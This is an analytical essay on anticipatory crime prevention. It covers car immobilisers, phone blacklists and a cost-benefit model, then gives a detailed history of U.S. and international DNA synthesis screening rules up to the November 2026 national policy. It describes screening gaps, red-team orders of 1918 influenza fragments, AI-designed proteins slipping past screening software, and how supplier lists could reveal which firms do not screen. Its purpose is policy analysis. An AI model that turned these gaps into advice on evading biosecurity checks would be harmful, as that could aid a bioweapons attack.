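# How well law enforcement and regulators have prepared for speculative technology harms

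## What it means to prepare for a crime before it happens

Police forces, legislators and regulators mostly deal with crimes already committed, but several times since the turn of the century they have also tried to prepare for crimes that a new technology seemed likely to bring. Four technologies have a long enough record to judge how well they did this and whether the effort was useful. Companies make synthetic DNA to order from sequences that customers send in, and officials have long feared that someone would use it, or a gene-editing kit sold to amateurs, to make a dangerous germ. Small drones can carry a camera or a package over a fence, which made smuggling, spying and attacks from the air easy to imagine. 3D printers let people make gun parts at home, with no dealer and no serial number. Deepfakes are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show a real person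 doing or saying something they did not, and lawmakers expected them to disrupt elections. Police and regulators now face the same kind of problem with AI-enabled crime, in which AI does part of the work, such as writing, impersonating, coding or running the operation.

A speculative harm is one that is technically plausible and publicly feared but has not yet happened, or has happened too rarely for anyone to measure. For example, Farrell and Whitehead (2008) warned in *Anticipating Mobile Phone 'Smart Wallet' Crime* that phones that doubled as payment cards would attract a new wave of theft and violence. Early preparation is any law, tool, programme or working relationship that people set up mainly because of a speculative harm. An old smuggling statute that turns out to cover drones doesn't count, because nobody passed it with drones in mind and it is therefore little evidence of foresight.

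### Crime harvests and retrofits

This kind of preparation is unusual. More often, a firm launches a product without considering how thieves could use it, thieves work it out, and crime jumps. The British criminologist Ken Pease called that jump a crime harvest. A retrofit is a protection added to a product or system after the harvest has begun. *Future Imperfect*, Paul Ekblom's article from winter 2001/02, applied Pease's term to products like mobile phones and opened with more everyday cases of offenders exploiting something new. A borough hands out wheelie bins, and within weeks burglars are standing on them to get over garden walls and hiding loot inside. A mail-order catalogue sells a spanner that grips bolts of any shape, and every public building that relied on odd-shaped bolts loses that protection.

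Cars show how long a retrofit can take and how well it can work. *Scientific American* published an article on "anti joy ride devices" in January 1910. Australia made electronic immobilisers, which stop the engine unless the key transmits the right code, compulsory on new cars in July 2001. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* reports that in 2000, among cars registered after 1991, thieves took 29.0 in every 10,000 that had an immobiliser of the approved standard and 47.8 in every 10,000 that had none. Western Australia paid owners a small subsidy to fit immobilisers to old cars, and those cars had a theft rate about a third lower than cars of similar age without them. The paper warns that the two groups in such comparisons are never quite alike. Farrell's *The Great American Car Crime Decline* addresses that problem with a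 matched control group and still finds that thefts of American cars with immobilisers fell 80 percent relative to the controls.

A retrofit can work very well, but it takes time because a rule about new cars does nothing for the cars already on the road. Ten years after the Australian rule took effect, 71 percent of the national fleet had an approved immobiliser.

The phone industry was slow to protect handsets against theft. Networks have shared a global blacklist of stolen handsets since 1996, which in principle makes a listed phone useless to a thief anywhere. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) explained why theft continued. A 2012 industry count found only eight countries in which every network exchanged its list daily, and thieves learned to reprogram handsets' serial numbers, so that perhaps 5 to 8 percent of the phones in use in Britain had a false one. Manufacturers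 later added "kill switches" that lock the handset itself, but Apple made such a lock the default on iPhones worldwide only in June 2026, some thirty years after phone theft took off. *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that reactivations of stolen phones had fallen by 60 percent. The lock's effect on theft itself is harder to predict, partly because other measures also reduce it. *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'* (Carey, 2026) reported that London police had just halved thefts in one hotspot with a two-year campaign of their own.

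Manufacturers have reasons to delay adding security features, which cost money, have uncertain benefits, and mostly prevent losses that fall on other people. In Britain in 2003–04, the average household burglary cost the victim £846 in stolen property and the criminal justice system £1,137, according to figures in the Australian paper. Offenders have no such reasons to wait, and Bowers and Johnson note in *Facing the Future of Crime* that they move much faster than legislatures. Their example is smart speakers and doorbells, which were already in people's homes when Britain brought in security rules for such products in 2023.

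### Ekblom's case for anticipation

Ekblom, who worked in the Home Office's research directorate, argued in his article for doing better than this. He ranked reacting after a crime wave as the worst response, scanning for new criminal methods and quickly warning people as better, and anticipating the wave and avoiding it as best. He favored anticipation because offenders adapt. Car thieves, for example, learned to silence a common alarm with quick-setting foam, which made the alarm much less effective. Knowledge of what works in crime prevention is therefore, in his phrase, a "wasting asset", and a police force that only replaces what has failed is always behind.

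He separated two jobs that officials tend to confuse. Risk assessment covers changes in the world that could make crime easier. Crime impact assessment covers an organisation's own plans, much as an environmental assessment does, and examines how offenders might exploit a new benefit system or tobacco duty. He thought neither job could be done just by extending past trends. A statistical model can predict more property crime when the economy turns, but it can't predict a new product such as the wheelie bin. People have to "think thief", which means going through a product or policy the way an offender would, using some theory of how crimes happen to check their reasoning.

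Ekblom wrote that perfect foresight is impossible and that "being caught unawares and false alarms can both be costly." A fair judgement of early preparation has to count both kinds of error, but public debate usually focuses on whichever happened most recently.

The British government had by then already made an official attempt, setting up the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel in April 1999 to look up to 20 years ahead. The panel published its report, *Turning the Corner*, in December 2000. According to an American government summary, the report forecast that technology would let a single person commit much more far-reaching crimes, crime would globalise faster than police could follow, proof of identity would become central to security, electronic crime would keep growing, and property crime might fall while violence rose. The forecast about electronic crime has held up well. *Identifying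 and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention* (Johnson, 2024) cites survey estimates that online fraud and related offences are now as common in Britain as all traditional crimes combined.

The panel wanted manufacturers to crime-proof all new products, but the results the minister had listed by March 2002 were a framework for an e-crime strategy, a set of research projects and a review of gaps in research (Hansard, 2002). Ekblom, in his *Introduction* to the 2012 collection *Design Against Crime*, recalls that a panic about street robbery, caused mainly by phone theft, led the government to spend heavily on police overtime, which left a project on crime-free mobile phones short of money. The panel had been broadly right about where crime was going, but this changed little. More than twenty years later, Johnson still described academics, police and governments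 as reactive towards new forms of crime.

### Five kinds of preparation

The panel's story also shows why it helps to distinguish between kinds of preparation. Forecasting, the cheapest kind, includes expert panels, official trend papers and rankings of possible crimes, such as one that researchers drew up for AI in 2020. A forecast protects nobody until someone acts on it, and even the people who make it may not trust it much. The UK government's *Future technology trends in security* (2019) listed drones, synthetic biology and 3D printing as concerns, but said that planning which depends on predicting what will happen had become "much less effective".

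A law can forbid an act, require a firm to do something, or give police a new power. Britain, for example, banned the reprogramming of stolen handsets in 2002. Laws take a long time to write and even longer to repeal, they constrain law-abiding people before criminals, and enforcing them requires people with time and skill.

Technical countermeasures are devices and software that block or detect the crime, like the immobiliser. Once in place, they can work without anyone's cooperation, but Ekblom's wasting problem affects them most because offenders can buy the device and practise against it.

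A check at a control point monitors a step that most offenders must take and that a few firms or officials can watch, such as ordering DNA from a supplier. The phone blacklist is one such check, because every handset has to log in to a network. But a thief can evade it by finding one country outside the scheme or one way to disguise the handset, so the value of such checks depends on how complete their coverage is.

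The remaining kind of preparation is trained staff with outside contacts, which attracts the least attention. *How to police the future* (Ekblom, 2005) describes a scheme in which scientists, engineers and police reviewed innovations together, partly to recruit the scientists as "scouts" who would spot criminal uses in their own fields. Such a scheme produces people who know whom to call, rather than new devices or laws.

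### When a preparation is worth its cost

Suppose a harm has probability p of happening, would cause a loss L if it did, and would do a share r less damage if a certain measure were in place. On average the measure saves p × r × L. It is worth its cost C when

p × r × L > C

If a harm has a 5 percent chance of happening and would cause a $1 billion loss, a measure that prevents 30 percent of the loss has an expected saving of 0.05 × 0.30 × $1 billion, or $15 million. If the measure costs $10 million, an official who believes those numbers should buy it. But the margin is not large. The gain disappears if the measure prevents only 20 percent of the loss, and the measure costs more than it saves if the true chance of the harm is below 3.3 percent.

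That last figure is the break-even probability, C divided by r × L. It is often more useful than the sum, because people can judge whether p is above 3.3 percent without knowing it exactly. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied the method to the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to domestic security spending after the attacks of September 2001. They generously assumed that the added spending cut the risk by 45 percent. Even then, it would have broken even only if, without it, 1,667 attacks a year would have succeeded, each causing $100 million in damage. They blamed "probability neglect", the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how likely it is. The Department of Homeland Security had often scored possible targets by adding points for likelihood, vulnerability and consequences, so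 a target with no chance of attack could still rank near the top.

Multiplying the probability of a harm by the damage a measure would prevent can justify a purchase that looks bad whether or not the harm occurs. If 100 countries bought the $10 million measure, the decision would be sound in all of them. In 95, the harm would never occur, and an auditor would find $10 million spent on nothing. In the other five, the harm would cause $700 million of damage instead of $1 billion, and newspapers would report a disaster that the government failed to stop.

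Judging the measure is no easier if the 30 percent is a chance of stopping the harm altogether. On average, the harm then doesn't occur in 96.5 countries out of 100, and the measure prevented it in 1.5 of those, or about one in 64. The absence of harm in any one country therefore doesn't show whether the preparation worked or was a response to a false alarm. Telling the two apart requires other evidence: failed attempts on record, places or products that went without the measure (as in the car studies), or deliberate attempts to defeat it. British insurers were already running tests of that last kind, known in other fields as red-team tests, on new cars when Ekblom was writing.

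Politicians who worry about votes have reason to avoid spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with disaster spending and found that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness before it, even though the study estimates that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in damage. A later survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the public equally interested in relief and preparedness. Both findings can be true, because people may support preparedness in a survey without letting it affect their vote.

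### Waiting, and measures that pay off anyway

A measure that passes the cost test may still not be worth adopting today, because officials can learn more about the harm by waiting. Suppose clear signs of the harm would appear within a year, before most of the damage, and officials could then put a hurried version of the measure in place for the same $10 million. They would pay only in the 5 cases out of 100 where those signs appeared, or $0.5 million on average. Even if the hurried version prevented just 15 percent of the loss, it would save $7.5 million on average, for a net gain of $7 million, compared with $5 million for acting now. Waiting is better unless the late version would prevent less than 11 percent of the loss.

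Whether authorities can wait to prepare depends largely on how the harm arrives. Phone theft builds up over months, which gives them plenty of warning. The release of a deadly virus might come with no warning, so any preparation would have to be done beforehand.

Delay also makes a technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, when people could still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog. By the time everyone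 could see it, too many other things depended on the car as it was.

Collingridge thought calculations like the one above were hopeless for new technologies, because nobody knows the probabilities or even the full list of outcomes. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. By that standard, a law with an expiry date is better than one without. The philosopher Croy agreed that flexibility matters but pointed out that it costs money, and that no one can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. He also denied that officials are usually as ignorant as Collingridge supposed. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol cars.

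Croy's objection seems right for most of the harms at issue here. Police already have experience with guns and fraud, so they do not start from nothing when a gun is printed or a con artist uses a cloned voice. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), draw a related point from Collingridge's own work, that knowledge of similar decisions about other technologies may be what helps people avoid big mistakes with a new one.

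The safest measure to fund is one that is useful even if the forecast is wrong. If the $10 million pays for investigators and laboratory contacts who would do $8 million worth of ordinary work anyway, the speculative harm has to justify only the remaining $2 million, and the break-even probability drops from 3.3 percent to 0.7 percent. Mueller and Stewart find some support for this in Michael Sheehan, who had run counterterrorism for the New York police and thought that the most important work after September 2001 drew on existing capacity, while the big new budgets added little. This is one official's judgement, without measurements behind it, but he had seen the work from the inside.

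### Four tests

British police already have a scheme for grading crime-prevention measures. It covers effect, mechanism, the conditions under which a measure works, implementation and economics, and Bowers and Johnson note that reviews of this sort tend to stick to tried and tested methods. It also takes for granted that the crime exists. For a speculative harm that is the first thing to check, so the tests for early preparation are slightly different:

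1. Was the forecast right? This covers whether the harm came, and also whether it came in the form, at the scale and from the people that the forecasters expected.
2. Was the measure ready? A law without enforcement powers, or a detector that nobody in a police station can use, fails here however good the forecast was.
3. Did it change outcomes? The evidence has to be a comparison, a record of failed attempts or a red-team test, since quiet alone will not do.
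4. What did it cost? The budget is only part of it. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays from airport security pushed enough short-haul passengers into their cars to cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year. Nobody had entered those in the accounts.

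## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, 2002 to 2026

The alarm over synthetic DNA is the oldest of the four. Officials feared that someone would use it to build a biological weapon, but there is no known case of this, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Suppliers and governments have nevertheless worked for more than twenty years on one safeguard, synthesis screening, which means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer, before the supplier makes or ships it.

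A researcher who needs a gene usually orders it from a supplier instead of extracting it from an organism. She sends the sequence, written in letters that stand for DNA's building blocks (nucleotides), and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it to her. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210, and laboratories use such orders to develop vaccines, diagnostics and gene therapies. The fear is about viruses, because many have very short genomes. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion for a human, and virologists can build some viruses from ordered DNA without a sample of the natural virus.

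An order for synthetic DNA is a useful control point because it shows the supplier who is buying and what they want. A customer who buys a pipette reveals almost nothing about the purpose, but a sequence can show whether the customer wants a piece of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects, worked with research partners to assess more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

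The number of firms is also manageable. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and roughly 70 percent of them are in the United States, China and the European Union. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count of more than 700 known suppliers, taken from an online map of the industry. Only a small fraction of those suppliers publicly show that they screen.

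A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it and the firm asks the customer what the DNA is for. The firm then fills the order, refuses it or reports it. The specialist's time costs more than the software, which is inexpensive.

### A warning and a voluntary answer, 2002 to 2010

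In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook, in New York, announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that specialists had expected this since 1981, when a laboratory made the virus from a DNA copy of its genome. The advance in 2002 was making it without starting from the virus itself. Eckard Wimmer, of the Stony Brook team, told the *New York Times* that he meant the work as a warning about terrorists. The project cost $300,000, and the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000.

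Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, was among the first firms to check its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of government-regulated pathogens. In June 2004 George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed that suppliers check every order, that the government license machines and reagents, and that a national clearing house look for related orders at different firms. Governments have debated most of these ideas since then.

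Congress first tried to address the risk in December 2004, when it made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. It defined smallpox so broadly that the law arguably covered the far milder virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared they could commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. Two years later the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended repealing the law.

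In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that posed as little hazard as possible. His article showed that few suppliers checked such orders. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious customers. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

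The advisory board's December 2006 report recommended common screening standards and a rule that federal research money go only to buyers who used compliant suppliers. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, reasoning that they could update guidelines as the science changed and would not need a new regulator.

In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed screening orders automatically, without review by a human expert. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Other firms and outside critics objected, and the two withdrew the plan within months. That November five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept expert review.

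The Department of Health and Human Services published its voluntary guidance in October 2010. It asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to verify customers, compare orders with two existing official lists of pathogens and toxins, call the FBI if they couldn't resolve a concern, and keep records for eight years. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, praised the guidance as cheap and adaptable and argued against anything stricter. Some people in the industry thought it was weaker than their firms' own screening.

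### Towards a binding rule, 2010 to 2026

The voluntary system seemed adequate for several years. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that firms widely followed the guidance. It also repeated the advisory board's suggestion about federal grants, because federally funded scientists were a very large share of American buyers.

In 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues published a synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome most specialists had considered too large and awkward to build. Health officials held meetings about revising the guidance that year, let the effort lapse, restarted it in 2020 and issued a new version, still voluntary, in October 2023. The new version covered RNA as well as DNA, much shorter sequences, and harmful genes from organisms not on any official list. It also extended to customers, resellers and the makers of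 benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

Screening became a requirement through AI policy. In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told agencies to make screening a condition of research grants, and in April 2024 the White House published a framework for doing so. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a second, stricter stage planned for October 2026.

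Under this framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance. Biden's order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Department of Homeland Security to produce standards and stress tests to check their claims, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for a plan to cover buyers without federal funding.

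The deadline passed in August 2025 with no replacement. Epstein and colleagues heard from academic researchers who no longer knew whether even the 2023 guidance applied to them. In June, more than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to the science office to ask what had happened to the new framework. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Both administrations had wanted a binding rule, so opposition doesn't explain the delay.

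### The national policy of November 2026

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the link to federal money and changes nearly everything about how the government checks compliance.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding |
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 letters | 50 letters | 200 letters, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 letters |
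| Benchtop machines | Outside its scope | Makers to vet buyers and build in checks | Makers to vet buyers | Machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Who tests the screening | Nobody | Nobody | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST |

The fullest account of the new U.S. policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The policy requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified, check who the customer is, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run red-team tests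 on screeners and suppliers.

Verified screeners will have to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will have to report concerns that they can't resolve. Benchtop machines will have to block any job that a verified screener has not approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST sets.

The penalties apply to the buyer. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, also applies to compliance. The rules phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

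Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026), a Chinese report on *Science* magazine's coverage. He also doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds. Gronvall noted that the benchtop rule applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines already in laboratories but does not require it, leaving the same retrofit problem that slowed car immobilisers.

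The largest gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. By one estimate, about a quarter of the human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A future president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with the 2024 framework.

### Congress, Britain and the European Union

Only legislation can close those gaps, and no American bill has yet become law. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed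 on 31 August. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists it as still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. They would have to introduce the merged bill anew, because unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. The bills have unusual support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation helped organise.

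Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 and has since named mandatory screening as a priority. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every firm selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the act to be adopted in 2027 and report that it would allow fines of up to 5 percent of a firm's annual global revenue.

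American rules already affect some foreign suppliers, because a foreign firm that wants federally funded customers has to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases. IFP describes a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### What a test of 38 suppliers found

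The best-known red-team test took place while screening was still voluntary. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who also founded a group that offers free screening software, ran it with his colleagues and with the FBI's approval. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024) reported in his Senate testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, that 36 of them shipped the fragments, although the named buyer had no ties to influenza research. Twelve of those 36 belonged to the IGSC.

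The consortium called the study misleading. It said its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly, and had filled the orders because they knew of a connection with prominent MIT laboratories. If so, the test is weaker evidence about whether a stranger's orders would be filled. Esvelt's account of the buyer is hard to reconcile with the consortium's, and the published summaries don't show which is right.

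Either way, nobody broke a rule. The 1918 virus is under strict federal control, but Esvelt testified that anyone could legally buy enough DNA to make it, as long as the DNA came in pieces. The test therefore measured the guidance at least as much as the firms. He also told the senators that the IGSC had asked Congress for regulation because suppliers had no official way to tell which researchers and projects were legitimate.

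An IFP paper also concluded that screening across the industry was too weak to stop a determined buyer. It reviewed three unpublished studies, one of which its authors helped carry out with industry and government. The authors fund work on screening and have an interest in the answer, and outsiders can't check the studies, which remain secret for security reasons. But a supplier trade group has asked for regulation, and 36 firms failed a test or, by the group's account, passed it under inadequate rules. Both facts also suggest that the rules are too weak.

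### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

Researchers worried that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening software would not recognise. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers and several makers of screening software reported in *Science* that some of the software did miss such designs. The makers patched their software during the study, and the patched versions flagged all but 3 percent of the dangerous sequences in a second test.

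A further study by many of the same people, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested four patched tools on pieces of 5,505 dangerous sequences, with 1,036 harmless ones as a control. Two did about as well on pieces as on whole sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides, the length in the 2026 policy. The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

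The four tools still varied widely on pieces of 50 nucleotides, scoring between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance. A supplier could therefore choose a tool that works well on ordinary threats and poorly on designed ones. The sample also somewhat favoured the software, because the team used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had detected when whole. The results provide little information about the 3 percent that escaped detection in the first study.

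Laboratory work with harmless stand-in proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein so much that patched software misses it while keeping the protein functional. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as the tools improve. Researchers have begun work on software that would predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles, but none of it is ready for use.

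Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written at Sentinel Bio the day after the new policy came out, that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. They are leading funders of this work, and they say they would move their money elsewhere if screening stopped being robust.

### How much partial coverage is worth

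Two of IFP's targets for 2030 are that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen and that 90 percent catch dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests. Suppose that 80 percent screen, that 90 percent of those catch a dangerous order, and that a buyer picks a supplier at random. The order gets through if it reaches one of the 20 percent that don't screen, or one of the 80 percent that do but miss it:

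0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28

A single order therefore passes 28 percent of the time. If a buyer needs three orders to pass, and the results are independent, all three pass about 2 percent of the time (0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28). If only 20 percent of suppliers screen, a single order passes 82 percent of the time and all three pass 55 percent of the time. IFP's own model, which also allows for deterrence, arrests and repeated attempts, shows a similar pattern, in which patchy screening does almost nothing and the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent.

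The 2 percent figure holds only if one refusal ends the whole attempt, which can happen when suppliers report the buyer to the FBI. If they merely decline the order, the buyer can try elsewhere, and at least one of three tries succeeds 63 percent of the time. The reporting rules in the 2026 policy therefore matter, though they have attracted less notice than the screening rules. The 2 percent also assumes that suppliers miss orders independently, which is generous because suppliers that use the same software will tend to miss the same orders.

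This arithmetic doesn't apply to a buyer who knows which supplier doesn't screen, because that order will pass whether coverage is 80 or 99 percent. IFP therefore wants buyers to remain unsure which suppliers screen. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police find a stolen car. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars were equipped.

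The 2026 policy could make it easier for buyers to avoid screening. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department will publish a list of Adherent Suppliers. Grant holders need the list to know which suppliers they may use, but anyone can also use it to work out which firms have not qualified. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem, and I find this a stronger argument for S. 3741 than the policy's omission of a quarter of pathogen research.

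### Why two decades of warning produced voluntary rules

Suppliers pay for screening, but nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. One study that IFP cites put the cost of a manual customer check at $14.04, which is 7 to 20 percent of the price of a new customer's single order of $70 to $210. A competitor that skips the check can undercut by that much. As DNA prices fall, screening takes up a larger share of the price every year. Fear of blame is also a weak incentive, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its supplier without good records. Responsible firms therefore asked for regulation, which would make their competitors pay too.

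Governments had their own reasons to hold back. No attack had occurred, so the public wasn't demanding action, and voters seldom reward preparation. Dangerous sequences were also hard to define. In 2010 the American National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous, and the smallpox law of 2004 had already shown the risk of Congress writing a definition into criminal law too early.

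A more favourable view is that voluntary screening built what the 2026 policy relies on. Suppliers created a shared database of regulated pathogens. Non-profits developed free screening software, including the Common Mechanism, which *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes as a baseline that any supplier can use. An industry-backed consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) reported that NIST's set of test sequences worked well and that industry generally supported its pass and fail marks. NIST can verify screeners by October 2027 only because screeners and tests already exist.

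This seems right about the tools, but it doesn't explain why the funding condition took so long. The advisory board proposed that condition in 2006, and checking customers needs no advance in biology. Wheeler and colleagues themselves noted that firms kept separate lists of dangerous sequences, so a customer could take an order from one firm to another until one accepted it, and that suppliers needed further incentives. Voluntary rules seem to have been reasonable in 2010 but a poor choice by 2018, when the synthesis of horsepox had changed the threat and the health department let its review lapse.

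### The four tests

Building a virus from its sequence became cheaper and became possible for larger viruses, much as early warnings had suggested, but nobody is known to have used the technology in an attack. Sceptics have long argued that hands-on skill is the real barrier, and a trial that Sentinel Bio co-funded partly supports them. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, and access to mid-2025 chatbots did not substantially help with completing the full set needed to make a virus. However, the chatbot group did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the absence of attacks up to 2026 is weak evidence about the next ten years.

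Screening was not ready for most of this period. An attacker in 2010, 2018 or 2024 would have faced checks at the larger firms and uneven checks at smaller ones, and no firm had a legal duty to check. A verified system will not fully cover federally funded buyers until October 2027.

It is unknown whether screening changed outcomes. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Mehta and Hopkins, who together cover the whole history, describe an attacker whom screening stopped. Screening may have deterred people who never placed an order, but the only substantial public evidence is the 2024 test, which suggests that screening had little effect.

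Screening has cost little. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. This implies an annual cost of about £60 million. The benefit depends on a guess about how likely an engineered pandemic is, but screening would still break even if the true likelihood were only 29 percent of that guess. Mehta and Hopkins also see a risk that rules will favour large suppliers, which can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones.

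But screening has little use if the forecast is wrong. Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

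## Police outreach to amateur biologists and rules on home gene-editing kits, 2004 to 2026

Synthesis screening deals with suppliers, but the FBI has also spent years getting to know amateur biologists, who were among the customers officials feared. They experiment in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories. Few are complete beginners. In a 2021 survey of the movement cited in *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025), 76 percent of respondents held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. The movement grew up in American cities in the 2000s as equipment became cheaper, and its projects range from home-made sensors to plants that glow in the dark.

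Beginners can start with a mail-order kit, typically by altering harmless bacteria or yeast. Many kits use CRISPR, a tool that changes DNA at a chosen point. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes a *New Yorker* writer who had done no laboratory work since high school. She bought a $209 kit from The Odin, a Californian company, and in one weekend changed a single letter in the DNA of some *E. coli* bacteria, making them resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin. *E. coli* with that resistance are already common in American meat. Mehlman and colleagues are more worried that someone could one day make bacteria that doctors can't treat. Building a virus would be far harder than using a kit like hers.

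### The Kurtz case, 2004 to 2008

In May 2004 Steven Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, woke to find that his wife had died in her sleep, and called 911. The police who came saw petri dishes and laboratory equipment and reported them. According to *Exhibit showcases Buffalo artist's legal battle* (Thompson, 2008), the Joint Terrorism Task Force sent dozens of agents, some in protective suits, while television crews filmed. The investigation kept Kurtz out of his home for eight days, and agents seized his car. The bacteria were for an exhibit about genetically modified food, and his books on anthrax and germ warfare were for another art project about the cost of germ warfare programmes.

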